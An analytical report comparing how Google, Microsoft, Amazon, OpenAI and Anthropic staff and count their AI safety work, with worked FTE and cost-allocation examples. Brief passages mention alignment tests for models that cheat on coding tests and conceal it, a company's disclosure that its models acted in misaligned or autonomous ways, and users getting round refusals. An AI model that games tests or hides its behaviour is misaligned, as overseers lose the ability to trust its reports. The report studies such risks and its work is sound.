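# Safety Staffing and Resources at Google, Microsoft and Amazon Compared with OpenAI and Anthropic

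## The companies compared and the kinds of safety work

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, such as the models behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Two kinds of organization build these models. Big-technology AI divisions, such as Google DeepMind and those at Microsoft and Amazon, belong to much larger companies that earn most of their money from other businesses. Standalone labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, build and sell frontier models as their main business.

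A frontier model needs many people who have no part in training it. They have to keep thieves from copying it, ban customers who abuse it, and find out before release whether it would help a person make a weapon. Google, Microsoft and Amazon had large security, content moderation and compliance departments before any of them had a frontier model. OpenAI and Anthropic began as small research groups and had to hire for these jobs as they grew. The large companies' models may be better protected as a result, but that depends on how many of those employees work on frontier models and how useful their expertise is for that work.

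### Five companies in late 2026

Google DeepMind has the clearest boundaries of the three companies' AI divisions. Google created it in 2023 by merging two labs, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London. The researchers stayed on separate continents, and people who spoke to The Straits Times for *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* said this complicated decision-making. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, published to staff in August 2026, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, said Koray Kavukcuoglu would lead the division and report to Pichai. Hassabis moved from daily management to the chair. Pichai also runs Search, YouTube and the cloud business. A safety team at Google DeepMind can in principle borrow people from those businesses, but it also competes with them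 for his attention.

Microsoft trains its own models and also distributes OpenAI's through its Copilot assistants and its cloud service, Azure. Amazon trains the Nova models and sells them through its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, alongside models from other developers.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic have usable staff totals, and OpenAI's is uncertain. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to its stock-market filing, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The best figure for OpenAI is 4,500 in March 2026, with a plan to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. The Financial Times got this from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*. These totals don't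 establish that Anthropic is now the larger company, because they are half a year apart. If OpenAI grew steadily towards 8,000, it would have had about 6,800 employees by the end of September, but this estimate assumes that it kept to its plan.

Epoch AI (2025), a research group that collects data on the industry, found in September 2025 that Google DeepMind had far more staff than OpenAI or Anthropic, which each had thousands of full-time employees. Anthropic has grown by about 170% since, so the ranking may have changed. Company-wide totals for Microsoft and Amazon don't help with this comparison because they mostly count people whose work doesn't involve AI models.

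Even accurate staff totals would not be directly comparable. Epoch AI notes that many OpenAI employees hold support jobs whose counterparts at Google are not counted as AI staff, and that some people who work on AI at large companies are outside the AI division. Companies also differ in what they outsource. Headcounts reported in newspapers may be months old, a problem Epoch AI warns about in its own estimates of revenue per employee. The difference in support jobs matters most for comparing safety staff, because the total for a lab such as OpenAI includes the lawyers, security engineers and enforcement staff who look after its models, while Google DeepMind's total can leave out people elsewhere in Google who do the same for Gemini.

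A lab can also grow without adding safety staff. Sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions over a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's, in Epoch AI's count of job postings. Technical employees fell from 61% to 56% of Anthropic's workforce over a year, as sales, finance and recruitment grew faster, according to a company study summarised in Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. In the same study, the AI agents that Anthropic's employees direct were working about six hours for every human hour by August 2026, and 19 in the research organisations. Nobody knows how many agent hours equal one human hour. If an agent hour is worth more than a tiny fraction of a human hour, headcounts have become a poor measure of how much work a lab gets done, including safety work.

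Financial ties further blur the line between the two arrangements. Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI in February 2026, as OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced. Amazon and Google have also both invested in Anthropic, and both sell models that compete with Anthropic's. Such partners do not necessarily get a vote, since Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of stock that carries almost no voting rights and is held mainly by "strategic business partners." But Anthropic depends heavily on large companies. It has $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, and its big suppliers include Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The term "standalone" refers to who directs a lab and what it sells, and a standalone lab may still be unable to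 operate without the large companies.

### Six kinds of safety work

"Safety work" covers jobs with little in common, so a safety headcount can include both a virologist and a lobbyist. This section divides the work into six kinds. Anthropic describes most of them in its Transparency Hub (last updated in July 2026), a set of pages on how it meets its voluntary commitments. These pages are good evidence that the jobs exist, but because Anthropic wrote them, they are weak evidence that anyone does the jobs well.

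Alignment research tries to make models pursue what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. A typical task is to give a model a programming job with a loophole in the tests, let it work unsupervised, and check whether it cheats and whether it admits this afterwards. Mint quotes the first risk factor in Anthropic's prospectus, which is that the company's models have already behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways".

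Dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could give serious help with, for example, a biological weapon or a cyberattack. To test for help with a biological weapon, specialists might work out where an amateur would get stuck, put those problems to the model, and grade its answers against what an expert knows. The test measures ability because a model that refuses a request may still be able to answer it, and users keep finding ways round refusals. Outside bodies also do some of this work, and Anthropic lists among them the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and METR, an independent evaluation organisation.

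Safeguards limit misuse once customers have the model. They include classifiers (automatic filters that look for forbidden requests and answers), monitoring, account bans and usage rules. One task is tuning a classifier to stop someone writing ransomware but let through a security professional looking for flaws in her own company's software, even though the two can type nearly the same words. Anthropic handles this partly through a verification programme, which loosens the restrictions on some models for professionals who apply and are accepted. Safeguards staff who do their job well will often be telling the lab to turn away paying customers. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, a group that probably includes rival labs training on its models' answers, as Mint reports. On the $33 billion the company took in over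 nine months, that would be roughly $2 billion.

Security teams keep intruders out of the company's systems, and above all away from the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weight files can run the model without the company's classifiers or the risk of an account ban, so a single theft can undo most of the safeguards team's work. To control access, Anthropic keeps its models behind two-party controls, which prevent any employee from getting in alone, and checks each user's permission separately.

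Governance and compliance staff write the company's rules and collect proof that it follows them. Their central document is the frontier safety framework, a published policy that requires stronger security or tighter safeguards if an evaluation shows that a model has crossed a stated capability threshold. Anthropic published its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and revised it in February 2026. In December 2025 it added a second, which covers its legal duties, including those under California's SB 53. The staff also prepare risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, shares with its board, and opens to outside review.

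Public policy is work on the rules that governments and standards bodies write. A policy employee might draft the company's reply when NIST, the American standards agency, asks the industry how to secure AI agents. It is debatable whether this work belongs under safety, because policy employees can argue for strict rules or against them, and a headcount includes them either way.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon already did much of this work before they built frontier models. They had security departments, compliance offices and lobbyists, as well as trust and safety teams, which write and enforce rules against abuse of a company's services. They had to create alignment research and dangerous-capability evaluation, since search engines and online shops needed neither. Google had a head start because it bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind had AI safety researchers years before it merged with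 Google Brain. Safeguards involve both familiar work, such as banning accounts, and new work, such as training classifiers to recognise dangerous chemistry questions.

The standalone labs started with researchers and added corporate functions later, often by hiring from companies that had run them for years. Anthropic's chief information security officer came from Netflix, and its chief technology officer came from Stripe after leading engineering teams at Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). Its alignment lead came from OpenAI. A large company's lead in a long-established function therefore lasts only until a lab can hire away the people with the experience, though whole departments are harder to move than executives.

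### The argument in three premises

The case for the large companies runs like this:

1. Large companies have more staff in the relevant functions than standalone labs do.
2. Those staff work on frontier models.
3. Their skills fit the risks that frontier models pose.

If all three hold, frontier models from large companies get more useful safety work than those from standalone labs.

Safety headcounts can't be compared without also knowing how much time staff spend on frontier models and how much of their knowledge applies to frontier risks. The three factors roughly multiply. Staff time is measured in full-time equivalents, or FTEs. One FTE is one person's full working time, so two people at half time make one. Suppose a company announces 1,000 safety staff, of whom 100 work on frontier models full time and 900 spend a twentieth of their time on them. That comes to 145 FTEs. If only half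 of what the 900 know applies to frontier risks, the useful total falls to about 122. A lab with 150 dedicated people would then be ahead, with less than a sixth of the announced number. These figures are invented, and different ones could reverse the result.

Converting part-time work to full-time equivalents can slightly understate the large company's resources, because a twentieth of a specialist's year can be worth more than its share suggests. A lab that needs an expert in Brazilian data law for two weeks has to find and pay one, while Google probably already employs one. The conversion can also overstate those resources, since 900 people who each think about frontier models for two hours a week are unlikely to notice what 45 full-time people would.

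The first premise, that the large companies have an advantage, is plausible for the functions they inherited but much less certain for alignment research and dangerous-capability evaluation, where everyone started with little and the labs started early. The second premise is closer to true by default at a standalone lab, where security and enforcement staff have little else to protect. At a large company, it needs evidence of what staff are assigned to and how they spend their time. Whether the third premise holds probably depends on the kind of work. A security engineer with ten years' experience stopping intruders can apply most of it to protecting model weights, but a moderator who removes violent videos learns little about pathogens from that work.

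More work on a model makes it safer only if the people who find a problem can get somebody to delay the release or change the product, and staff counts don't measure whether they have that authority.

Any of the three premises could be false even if the other two are true, so the next sections test each one, starting with the headcounts that Microsoft, Google and Amazon announce.

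## The safety headcounts that Microsoft, Google and Amazon announce

Microsoft has published the most detailed safety headcounts of the three large companies, but its reports since 2024 have left them out. Google and Amazon have announced much larger numbers, which cover people who review videos or catch counterfeit goods. None of these figures counts only the people who work on the safety of frontier models, so they don't show whether the large companies have more of them than OpenAI or Anthropic.

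### Microsoft's counts for 2023 and 2024

Microsoft's figures are for "responsible AI", its term for work on issues such as the fairness, privacy, reliability and misuse of AI products. In May 2023 Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, announced that "nearly 350 people" did such work, 129 of them (about 37%) full time, according to Mackie's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'*. The other 220 or so also had other duties, so the team's effective size depends on how much of their time they gave to responsible AI. The whole group would amount to about 150 full-time equivalents if they gave a tenth of their time, and about 240 if they gave half.

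Crampton promised to hire more people and move more of the existing staff to full-time work. She also confirmed that Microsoft had dissolved its Ethics and Society team, which had pioneered responsible AI at the company. Mackie reported that seven people lost their jobs and most of the others moved elsewhere in Microsoft. A change like this can easily be hidden in a headcount, because anyone who moved to a product group and kept some responsible AI duties could still be one of the 350.

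The second count comes from Microsoft's first transparency report on responsible AI, published in May 2024. Nguyen (2024) reported in *Microsoft says it released 30 responsible AI tools in the past year* that the team had grown 16.6% in the second half of 2023, from 350 to over 400 people, which implies about 408. Microsoft said more than half of them worked on responsible AI full time, which means at least 204 people, up from 129.

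The full-time staff therefore grew by at least 58%, so the headline figure of 16.6% understated the improvement. Full-time posts rose by at least 75 while the whole team grew by 58 people, so the part-time group must have shrunk by roughly 17 or more. Some part-timers probably switched to full-time work, as Crampton had promised. Others may have left, or Microsoft may have changed whom it counted.

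### What replaced the headcount

Neither Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) nor its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) gives a headcount for responsible AI staff. Both report counts of activity instead. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's models and products to find weaknesses before outsiders do, carried out 67 operations in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. Product teams submitted over 1,300 generative AI cases for expert guidance in 2024, and nearly 2,500 in the year to June 2026. A separate programme for sensitive uses, such as software that helps decide who gets healthcare, received more than 450 cases in the same 12 months.

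Activity counts measure output better than headcounts do, because a large team may not get much done. But they leave out how much work went into each case, which might take an expert an hour or months. By 2026, Microsoft had employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and software then sent them the requirements that applied to it. Without a headcount, nobody outside the company can tell whether it handled nearly twice as many cases by adding staff, improving its tools or spending less time on each.

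Other numbers in the two reports cover too many people to be much help in counting specialists. In both years, 99% of Microsoft's employees had completed a course on business conduct that includes responsible AI. The 2026 report says Microsoft's responsible AI training reached more than 20,000 engineers, policymakers and customers, so that figure isn't limited to staff. Microsoft's web summary of the same report says nearly 20,000, a small discrepancy that raises some doubt about how carefully the company checks its round numbers.

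Microsoft has written more about severe risks each year. Its 2025 report spent a few paragraphs introducing the Frontier Governance Framework, Microsoft's version of a frontier safety framework. Election deepfakes and a tool for radiologists each got at least as much space.

The 2026 report has considerably more. Microsoft had expanded the framework's coverage of loss of control and harmful manipulation, and it had worked with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks, including biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks were also among the most common subjects of the AI problems people reported to Microsoft's security response centre in 2025. These reports are weak evidence of real danger, because someone who gets a chatbot to answer a forbidden chemistry question may learn nothing they couldn't find in a textbook.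 They do suggest that some Microsoft staff now deal with severe risks as part of their ordinary work, though the company doesn't say how many.

### The Center for AI Policy's critique

The Center for AI Policy's *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024) was an American advocacy group's attempt to work out what the figure of 400 amounted to. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Almost half of the 400 have only part-time or occasional duties in responsible AI, so call it 300 FTEs.
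2. Microsoft had 7,133 AI employees in March 2023, according to the data company glass.ai, and has presumably hired more since.
3. So at most 4% of Microsoft's AI workforce works on responsible AI.
4. Much of what those people do is scientific or product research, which has little to do with safety.
5. The words "disaster", "catastrophe", "extreme", "weapon", "damage", "danger", "virus" and "nuclear" appear nowhere in the 40-page report.
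6. If Microsoft cares about extreme risks, it should say who works on them and what they do.

The Center presents the figure of 300 as a guess. If only just over half of the 408 worked full time on responsible AI, the rest would have had to spend nearly half their time on it to bring the total to 300. People with "occasional duties" probably spend less. If they spent a fifth of their time, the total would be about 245. The figure of 300 is therefore, if anything, too high, unless "more than half" meant something like 70%.

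The 4% figure is less certain than it looks. Dividing 300 by 7,133 gives 4.2%, but "at most" is wrong because the 300 was never an upper limit. On the same base, the share could range from 2.9%, if the part-timers contributed almost nothing, to 5.7%, if everyone worked full time. The base is an outside estimate that depends on who counts as an AI employee, and it is about nine months older than the headcount. The 408 may also include lawyers and policy staff whom glass.ai would not have counted among the 7,133. A share in the low single digits still seems likely, since glass.ai's estimate would have to be wrong by a large factor to change that.

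The Center gives no other company's figure to compare with 4%, and a percentage alone doesn't show whether a company has enough safety staff. At a company as large as Microsoft, 4% could be plenty of people for the work, while a small lab could assign a quarter of its staff to safety and still have too few.

The examples of product research are the weakest part of the critique. The Center quotes a passage about speeding up discovery in the natural sciences and attributes the work to the responsible AI team. A year later, Microsoft used almost the same words to describe one goal of a programme that gives outside academics access to AI models. If the 2024 passage also referred to that programme, the Center mistook the academics' work for that of Microsoft's own staff.

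The other examples are an Excel add-in that helps users assess code written by AI, a case study of how business users respond to explanations of AI answers, and research into when programmers find code suggestions helpful. The Center says this sounds more like "market research" than safety research. That seems right for the study of helpful suggestions. The add-in is harder to classify, since a person who catches a model's mistake before acting on it is safer in an ordinary sense. None of the three would help much against a model that could assist with a bioweapon. Still, a few examples can't establish the Center's claim that "a large portion of the team" spends its time this way.

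The word search is some evidence, but weaker than the Center suggests. "Hack" appears only once, in a reference to a hackathon, but people who work on AI security tend to write about jailbreaks, prompt injection and red teaming instead, and the 2024 report covered all three, judging by Nguyen's summary. It is harder to write about biological or nuclear weapons without using "weapon", "virus" or "nuclear". The absence of all three words suggests that Microsoft said little about severe risks when it described its programme in early 2024, though people at the company may still have been working on them. The finding is also out of date, since the 2026 report uses both "weapons" and "nuclear".

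Microsoft's defenders can fairly answer most of this by pointing out that the company never presented the 400 as a count of people working on frontier risks. It said they worked on responsible AI, which under its principles includes fairness, privacy and inclusiveness. The incidents of that period were also mostly of an everyday kind. Nguyen mentions a Copilot chatbot that told a user he might have nothing to live for, and an image generator that put cartoon characters in the cockpits of planes flying into the Twin Towers. A company with hundreds of millions of customers needs people to deal with such incidents, and it would be odd to criticise those people for lacking expertise in virology.

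The reply answers the charge that Microsoft exaggerated, but it also means that nobody should cite the headcount of 400 as evidence about frontier safety. The Center's final request is still valid despite the problems with the Center's arithmetic. Microsoft has since partly explained what it does about severe risks, but it still has not said how many people do that work.

### Much larger numbers for moderation, fraud and security

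Google's best-known figure dates from December 2017, six years before Gemini. Susan Wojcicki, then the chief executive of YouTube, wrote that Google aimed to have more than 10,000 people working in 2018 on content that might break its rules. She was responding to an outcry over disturbing videos aimed at children. The number was a target, so it doesn't show how many people Google had at the time. It could also include engineers who build filters as well as moderators who watch the videos.

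In its brand protection report for 2023, published in March 2024, Amazon said that it employed more than 15,000 people, including machine-learning scientists, software developers and investigators, and spent more than $1.2 billion to protect customers, brands and sellers from counterfeits, fraud and other abuse of its store. This figure can't be used as a count of Amazon's AI safety staff, which would surely be far smaller, though some of these employees would presumably be good at spotting people who open accounts under false names to misuse a chatbot.

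Microsoft's largest figure is for security. In November 2023, a few months after hackers linked to China broke into American officials' email accounts, it launched the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide programme to fix weaknesses in its own systems. In September 2024 it said it had dedicated the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the programme, more than 80 times its responsible AI headcount.

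Microsoft gave this figure in FTEs, a better unit than the other announcements used, but the figure is hard to interpret because the programme covers accounts, networks and software across the whole company. The total doesn't separate engineers who guard AI models from those who work on Outlook. Some of the general work must protect model weights too, since securing employees' logins keeps thieves from using them to reach the weights. The announcement gives no basis for estimating what share of the effort went into systems that hold model weights. At 1%, it would be 340 FTEs, probably more than the entire responsible AI team, and at 0.1% it would be 34.

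| Company | Date | Number | What is counted | Full-time share | Link to frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | May 2023 | Nearly 350 | People working on responsible AI | About 37% (129 people) | Some overlap, of unknown size |
| Microsoft | May 2024 | Over 400 | People working on responsible AI at the end of 2023 | More than half | Some overlap, of unknown size |
| Microsoft | September 2024 | 34,000 FTEs | Engineering effort on the Secure Future Initiative | Already in FTEs | Indirect, through general security |
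| Microsoft | 2025 and 2026 reports | None | Reviews, red-team operations and training instead | Not applicable | More text on severe risks, but no staff number |
| Google | December 2017 | Over 10,000 (target for 2018) | People working on content that might break Google's rules | Not stated | None; predates Gemini |
| Amazon | March 2024 | More than 15,000 | People protecting the store from counterfeits, fraud and abuse | Not stated | None stated |

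### How the figures inflate

Of the problems with these headcounts, the inclusion of part-time staff is the easiest to quantify. If Microsoft's part-timers spent a fifth of their time on responsible AI, its 2023 headcount was about twice the full-time equivalent. The 2024 headcount was about 1.7 times the full-time equivalent, because more of the staff were full time by then. Google's headcount can't be corrected this way because Google did not give a full-time share.

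Many of these part-timers are probably what Microsoft calls responsible AI champions, employees in product groups who help their colleagues follow the company's rules. Microsoft describes a wide "responsible AI community" that includes the champions, the AI Red Team, the engineers who build safety tools, an advisory committee and Microsoft Research. It is not clear how closely this community matches the 350 or the 400, but such a broad definition would make it easy for Microsoft to report a larger number.

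In the 2026 report, Microsoft defines the community broadly enough to include people whose job is to build custom AI products for its customers. They submitted about 30% of the sensitive cases that Microsoft reviewed that year. It is good that they know the rules and ask for reviews, but a total that included them would combine reviewers with people whose work needs review.

Some of the staff also work on the safety of other companies' products. By May 2024 Microsoft had released 30 responsible AI tools, with over 100 features, for customers who build their own AI systems. The time staff spend selling and supporting these tools does little to make frontier models safer, though a filter on a bank's chatbot may well prevent harm, and Microsoft may use the same filter itself.

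Outside workers can make a headcount overstate or understate a company's safety resources. Companies often outsource content moderation, so a figure for everyone who works on harmful content may include thousands of people who could be gone when a contract ends. A count of employees, however, leaves out outside experts. In the year to mid-2026, Microsoft used ten outside firms for general testing, in addition to the eight firms and institutes for severe risks, and more than 250 clinicians helped evaluate a health product before its release. Microsoft could therefore have access to more expertise in biological weapons than its own employees have, although an outside expert hired for a few weeks before a launch has less chance to influence how a model develops.

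Even an accurate safety headcount is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. The Center for AI Policy compared it with the size of the AI workforce, but the number of products would be at least as informative. If Microsoft's responsible AI team still had about 400 members, the nearly 2,500 generative AI cases in the latest year would come to about six per member. Only a handful of those cases can have been Microsoft's own new general-purpose models. The rest were mostly features and applications, which also took up the team's time. A standalone lab with 100 safety staff and only a few models might give each model much more attention.

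Microsoft's figure of 400 is also nearly three years old. It describes the end of 2023, and Anthropic's whole workforce grew more than fivefold in the last 21 months of the period since then. Microsoft's team may have grown or shrunk in that time, so comparing its old figure with a lab's current one could understate or overstate the team's relative size.

Some errors make the large companies look worse staffed than they are. An engineer who secures the servers a model runs on is doing safety work, but the responsible AI total probably leaves her out because she has a security job title. Counting her whole department, though, would add thousands of people who don't work on models. The responsible AI headcount is therefore probably too high for some kinds of frontier safety work and too low for others.

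## Assigning shared corporate staff to frontier model safety

The headcounts that large companies announce combine people who work on frontier models with people who serve many products at once. Comparing such a company with a standalone lab requires deciding what share of these shared staff to attribute to the models. Accountants have the same problem with joint costs, which are shared by several products. For example, a railway carries passengers with many kinds of ticket on one train, and its bills don't show how much it spent on each passenger.

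The best way to divide shared costs depends on the purpose. Oxera's *Allocation of indirect costs*, a guide from an economics consultancy, says there is "no right or wrong way" to do it, only better and worse ways of serving an objective. NERA's *Regulatory Approaches to Cost Allocation* (2001), a study for Britain's rail regulator, gives an example. A company that sets prices to cover its costs has to divide all of them among its products, but an investigator who suspects that one product subsidises another may not need to divide the shared costs.

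### Three rules for counting shared staff

Three rules are useful for safety staff, and each answers a different question:

- Pro rata: what share of the team's work concerns frontier models? A team of 100 that spends 5% of its hours on them counts as five people.
- Avoidable: which posts would go if the company stopped building frontier models?
- Replacement: how many people would a standalone lab have to hire to get the same protection?

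All three rules resemble cost measures in economics. The pro rata rule is a form of fully distributed costing, in which a company divides its whole shared bill according to some measure such as output or revenue. The avoidable rule corresponds to incremental cost, the extra cost of adding one product to the others. The replacement rule corresponds to stand-alone cost, which is what the product would cost if the company made nothing else. Economists use incremental and stand-alone cost to test for cross-subsidy. They have had much more practice than people who count safety staff, but Faulhaber (2005) still complained in *Cross-Subsidy Analysis with More Than Two Services* that people had often misunderstood and misapplied the tests in the 30 years since he set them out.

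The avoidable rule also needs to specify a time period. If a company cancelled its models, few security engineers would leave within a week, but the company might leave dozens of posts unfilled over two years. Oxera distinguishes the costs a company would save immediately from long-run incremental cost, which is usually larger.

### An invented team of 400

Suppose a company lists 400 people in responsible AI, of whom 220 work on it full time and 180 give it 20% of their time. These figures are invented, though the mix of full-time and part-time staff resembles Microsoft's. The 180 count as 36 full-time equivalents (FTEs), so the team comes to 256 FTEs. Half of its work concerns generative models, which leaves 128 FTEs. If 15% of that work deals with severe risks, such as weapons or loss of control, the company has about 19 FTEs on them.

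The 19 doesn't replace the 128 as the true size of the team, because it leaves out people who do other safety work on frontier models, such as stopping a chatbot from encouraging self-harm. The 19 is the number to compare with a lab's dangerous-capability evaluators, while the 128 is more fairly compared with a lab's safeguards and evaluation staff combined.

The result is sensitive to each of these shares. If the part-timers gave 10% of their time, 40% of the work concerned generative models and 10% of that concerned severe risks, the result would be about 10 FTEs. With shares of 30%, 60% and 20%, it would be 33. A company that knows only roughly how its staff spend their time can't justify a precise figure.

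Statistical offices long ago settled similar questions about research staff. In Spain, INE's *Staff on a full-time equivalent (FTE) dedicated to R&D* includes managers and office staff who directly serve the research. In the Basque Country, Eustat's *Personell (R&D)* counts people as full time if they spend at least 90% of their working day on research, and part time if they spend roughly 10% to 90%. A similar lower limit would help in counting responsible AI staff, because it would exclude employees who attend only one review meeting a quarter.

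### An invented security organization of 10,000

Security is harder to divide because so much of it protects everything at once. Suppose the same company has 10,000 security staff, and the rules give these results (again, all invented):

| Part of the organization | Staff | Pro rata | Avoidable | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of model weights and training systems | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
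| Incident response | 600 | 15 | 0 | 40 |
| Threat intelligence | 300 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Accounts, networks, software and offices | 9,060 | 135 | 0 | 190 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 40 | 300 |

The 40 people who guard the weights do nothing else, so they count in full under every rule. The 600-person incident-response team, which deals with break-ins, spends 2.5% of its hours on frontier models, equivalent to 15 full-time staff. The company would keep all 600 if it cancelled the models, since it would still have email and cloud customers to protect, so the team's avoidable number is zero.

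A lab would need more than 15 people for the same job because the job has to be staffed day and night. Covering one position for all 168 hours of a week takes more than four people on 40-hour weeks, and about five after allowing for holidays and sickness. If a lab needs eight people on duty at all times, it has to employ about 40, even if most shifts are quiet.

All three totals can therefore be correct. About 200 people's worth of work goes into protecting the models, cancelling them would save 40 posts, and a lab would need 300 people for the same protection. If C is the number of staff needed, F is frontier models and R is the rest of the business, then:

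avoidable = C(F + R) − C(R) = 10,000 − 9,960 = 40

replacement = C(F) = 300

The gap between them comes from economies of scope, the savings from serving several products together. A separate lab and a company without frontier models would together need 10,260 people, 260 more than the combined company employs. Applying the avoidable rule to both the company's models (40) and everything else (9,700) would leave those 260 people unassigned, while applying the replacement rule to both would count them twice. A company that claimed the replacement figure for each of its products could therefore report more security staff than it has.

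Oxera describes incremental cost as a floor for allocating shared costs and stand-alone cost as a ceiling. Here, that gives a range of 40 to 300 people. The pro rata figure can fall almost anywhere in that range, or outside it, depending on how the company measures a product's share. If frontier models brought in 1% of revenue, allocating staff by revenue would assign them 100 people. If they used 20% of the company's computing power, allocating by computing power would assign them 2,000, which is far above the ceiling and would make sense only if the company used 2,000 people for a job that 300 could do.

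Regulators have had to correct such choices. When Britain's competition authority investigated BT's charges for calls to mobile phones, it found that BT had allocated many costs by revenue. This overstated the cost of the calls, because much of their revenue went straight to other operators. The authority allocated most of those costs by call minutes instead, according to NERA. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI security too, because a model needs protection from theft before its release, when it earns nothing. Hours worked come closer to what the pro rata rule is supposed to measure.

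Game theory offers a compromise called the Shapley value. *Statistical Cost Sharing* (2017) defines it as the average of what a participant adds to the total, taken over every order in which the participants could be counted. Here the two participants are frontier models and the rest of the business, so there are two orders. Frontier models add 300 people if they are counted first and 40 if they are counted last, so their share is 170, and the rest of the business gets 9,830. This method counts every employee once, which makes it attractive for dividing a bill, but it is less useful for judging safety because 170 is neither the number of people doing the work nor the number a lab would need.

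The replacement rule is in principle the right one for comparing protection, because a lab's own security staff are already a stand-alone team. But it depends on a guess about a hypothetical lab. Berg and Weisman (1991), in *Incremental Costs for Incremental Decisions in Telecommunications*, preferred a rough estimate of the right number to a precise calculation of the wrong one. They were arguing for incremental cost, which suited their question about unfair pricing, but their advice also applies to the replacement figure. The guess should at least come with a breakdown like the one above, so that outsiders can challenge its parts.

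### When sharing helps and when it doesn't

Dividing shared staff pro rata can understate a large company's advantage, because some security work is just as useful to each team when more teams use it. Suppose a threat-intelligence team writes a report on how a group of hackers gets into corporate networks, and 50 product teams read it. The AI division can read it too, with almost no extra work for the team that wrote it. A pro rata calculation might assign the division about a fiftieth of the threat-intelligence team, even though it gets the whole report.

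Oxera distinguishes common costs, which arise when a company chooses to combine activities, from joint costs, which arise when one process inevitably yields several outputs. Timesheets can often divide common costs, such as those of an office that handles invoices for several products, but not joint costs, such as those of a well that produces both oil and gas. Investigating stolen model weights is common work because an engineer can record the hours. Repairing the company's login system is joint work because the same hour protects both the weights and everybody's email.

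Incident response is somewhere in between. A large team can take on another product cheaply while its members have time to spare, and they may be better at the job because they probably handle more break-ins in a year than a lab's team of 40 would. But a serious attack could use up that spare time. An intruder in the shared login system would threaten every product at once, so the AI division would need the team's help at the same time as every other division.

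Shared staff don't automatically have access to the models. Good security keeps most employees away from the model weights, so a company that protects its models well will have thousands of security staff who can't inspect them. Content moderators may also lack permission to read a chatbot's conversations, even if they are good at recognising abuse.

Shared teams also have to rank requests, and a fault that affects 500 million users will usually come before one in an unreleased model. That ranking could be a mistake for frontier models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. A model with no customers may therefore already be doing consequential work, and a team that ranks problems by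 customers affected would get to it last.

Authority is the hardest thing to share across departments. A security engineer outside the AI division who finds a flaw may be able to report it but not require a fix. Full-time safety staff can have the same problem. Zvi writes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in protest and blamed the industry's culture. One departing employee's account can't establish how OpenAI makes decisions, but it is a reason not to assume that companies follow the advice of dedicated safety staff.

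A large company should therefore be credited with the full replacement figure only if its shared staff can access the models and act on what they find. Good evidence of this would be reserved hours, permission to inspect the AI division's systems and a written right to delay a launch. Without such evidence, the pro rata figure is safer because it counts work the staff actually did.

### The same test for standalone labs

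Labs also have shared staff, such as security engineers who protect payroll and customer data as well as model weights. Suppose a lab employs 200 of these engineers, and they spend 60% of their time on models and the systems that train and run them. The pro rata rule counts 120 people. The avoidable rule counts all 200, because a lab that stopped building frontier models would have almost no business left to protect. The same reasoning would also count staff who do no safety work, such as the lab's cooks.

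The avoidable rule thus favours labs for a reason unrelated to how well they protect their models. Comparing the large company's 40 with the lab's 200 would suggest that the lab has five times the protection. The pro rata rule puts the large company ahead, 200 to 120. The replacement rule also puts it ahead, 300 to at most 200, but only if both figures treat payroll and customer data the same way. An independent lab has to protect its own payroll, so an estimate of how many people such a lab would need to hire can easily include some who do nothing for the models.

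Alignment research is harder to allocate between safety and product work. According to Anthropic's team page, *Alignment*, its researchers train Claude to be helpful, harmless and honest, and develop the personality of the assistant that Anthropic sells. A training method that makes Claude follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell. Developing such a method is joint work in Oxera's sense, so splitting it in half would be arbitrary.

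One way to test such work is to ask which parts a lab would drop if it cared only about sales. It would clearly keep training for helpfulness. It might cut back tests for hidden misbehaviour, but probably wouldn't end them, because customers don't want a coding agent that cheats. The answer would show how much the lab does beyond what its business requires, but not how much safety the work provides, since training that increases sales can also prevent harm. The fair approach is to count the whole alignment team, whether at a large company or a lab, and say that its work also improves the product.

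### The minimum disclosure

Outsiders can't apply any of these rules to the figures that companies now announce. Four pieces of information would make the figures comparable:

1. The number of FTEs in each function, such as alignment research, dangerous-capability evaluation, safeguards and security, with the rule used to assign shared staff.
2. The reporting line for each function, including who can delay a release.
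3. The computing power that safety work receives.
4. The denominator for every percentage, such as all employees, AI staff or research computing.

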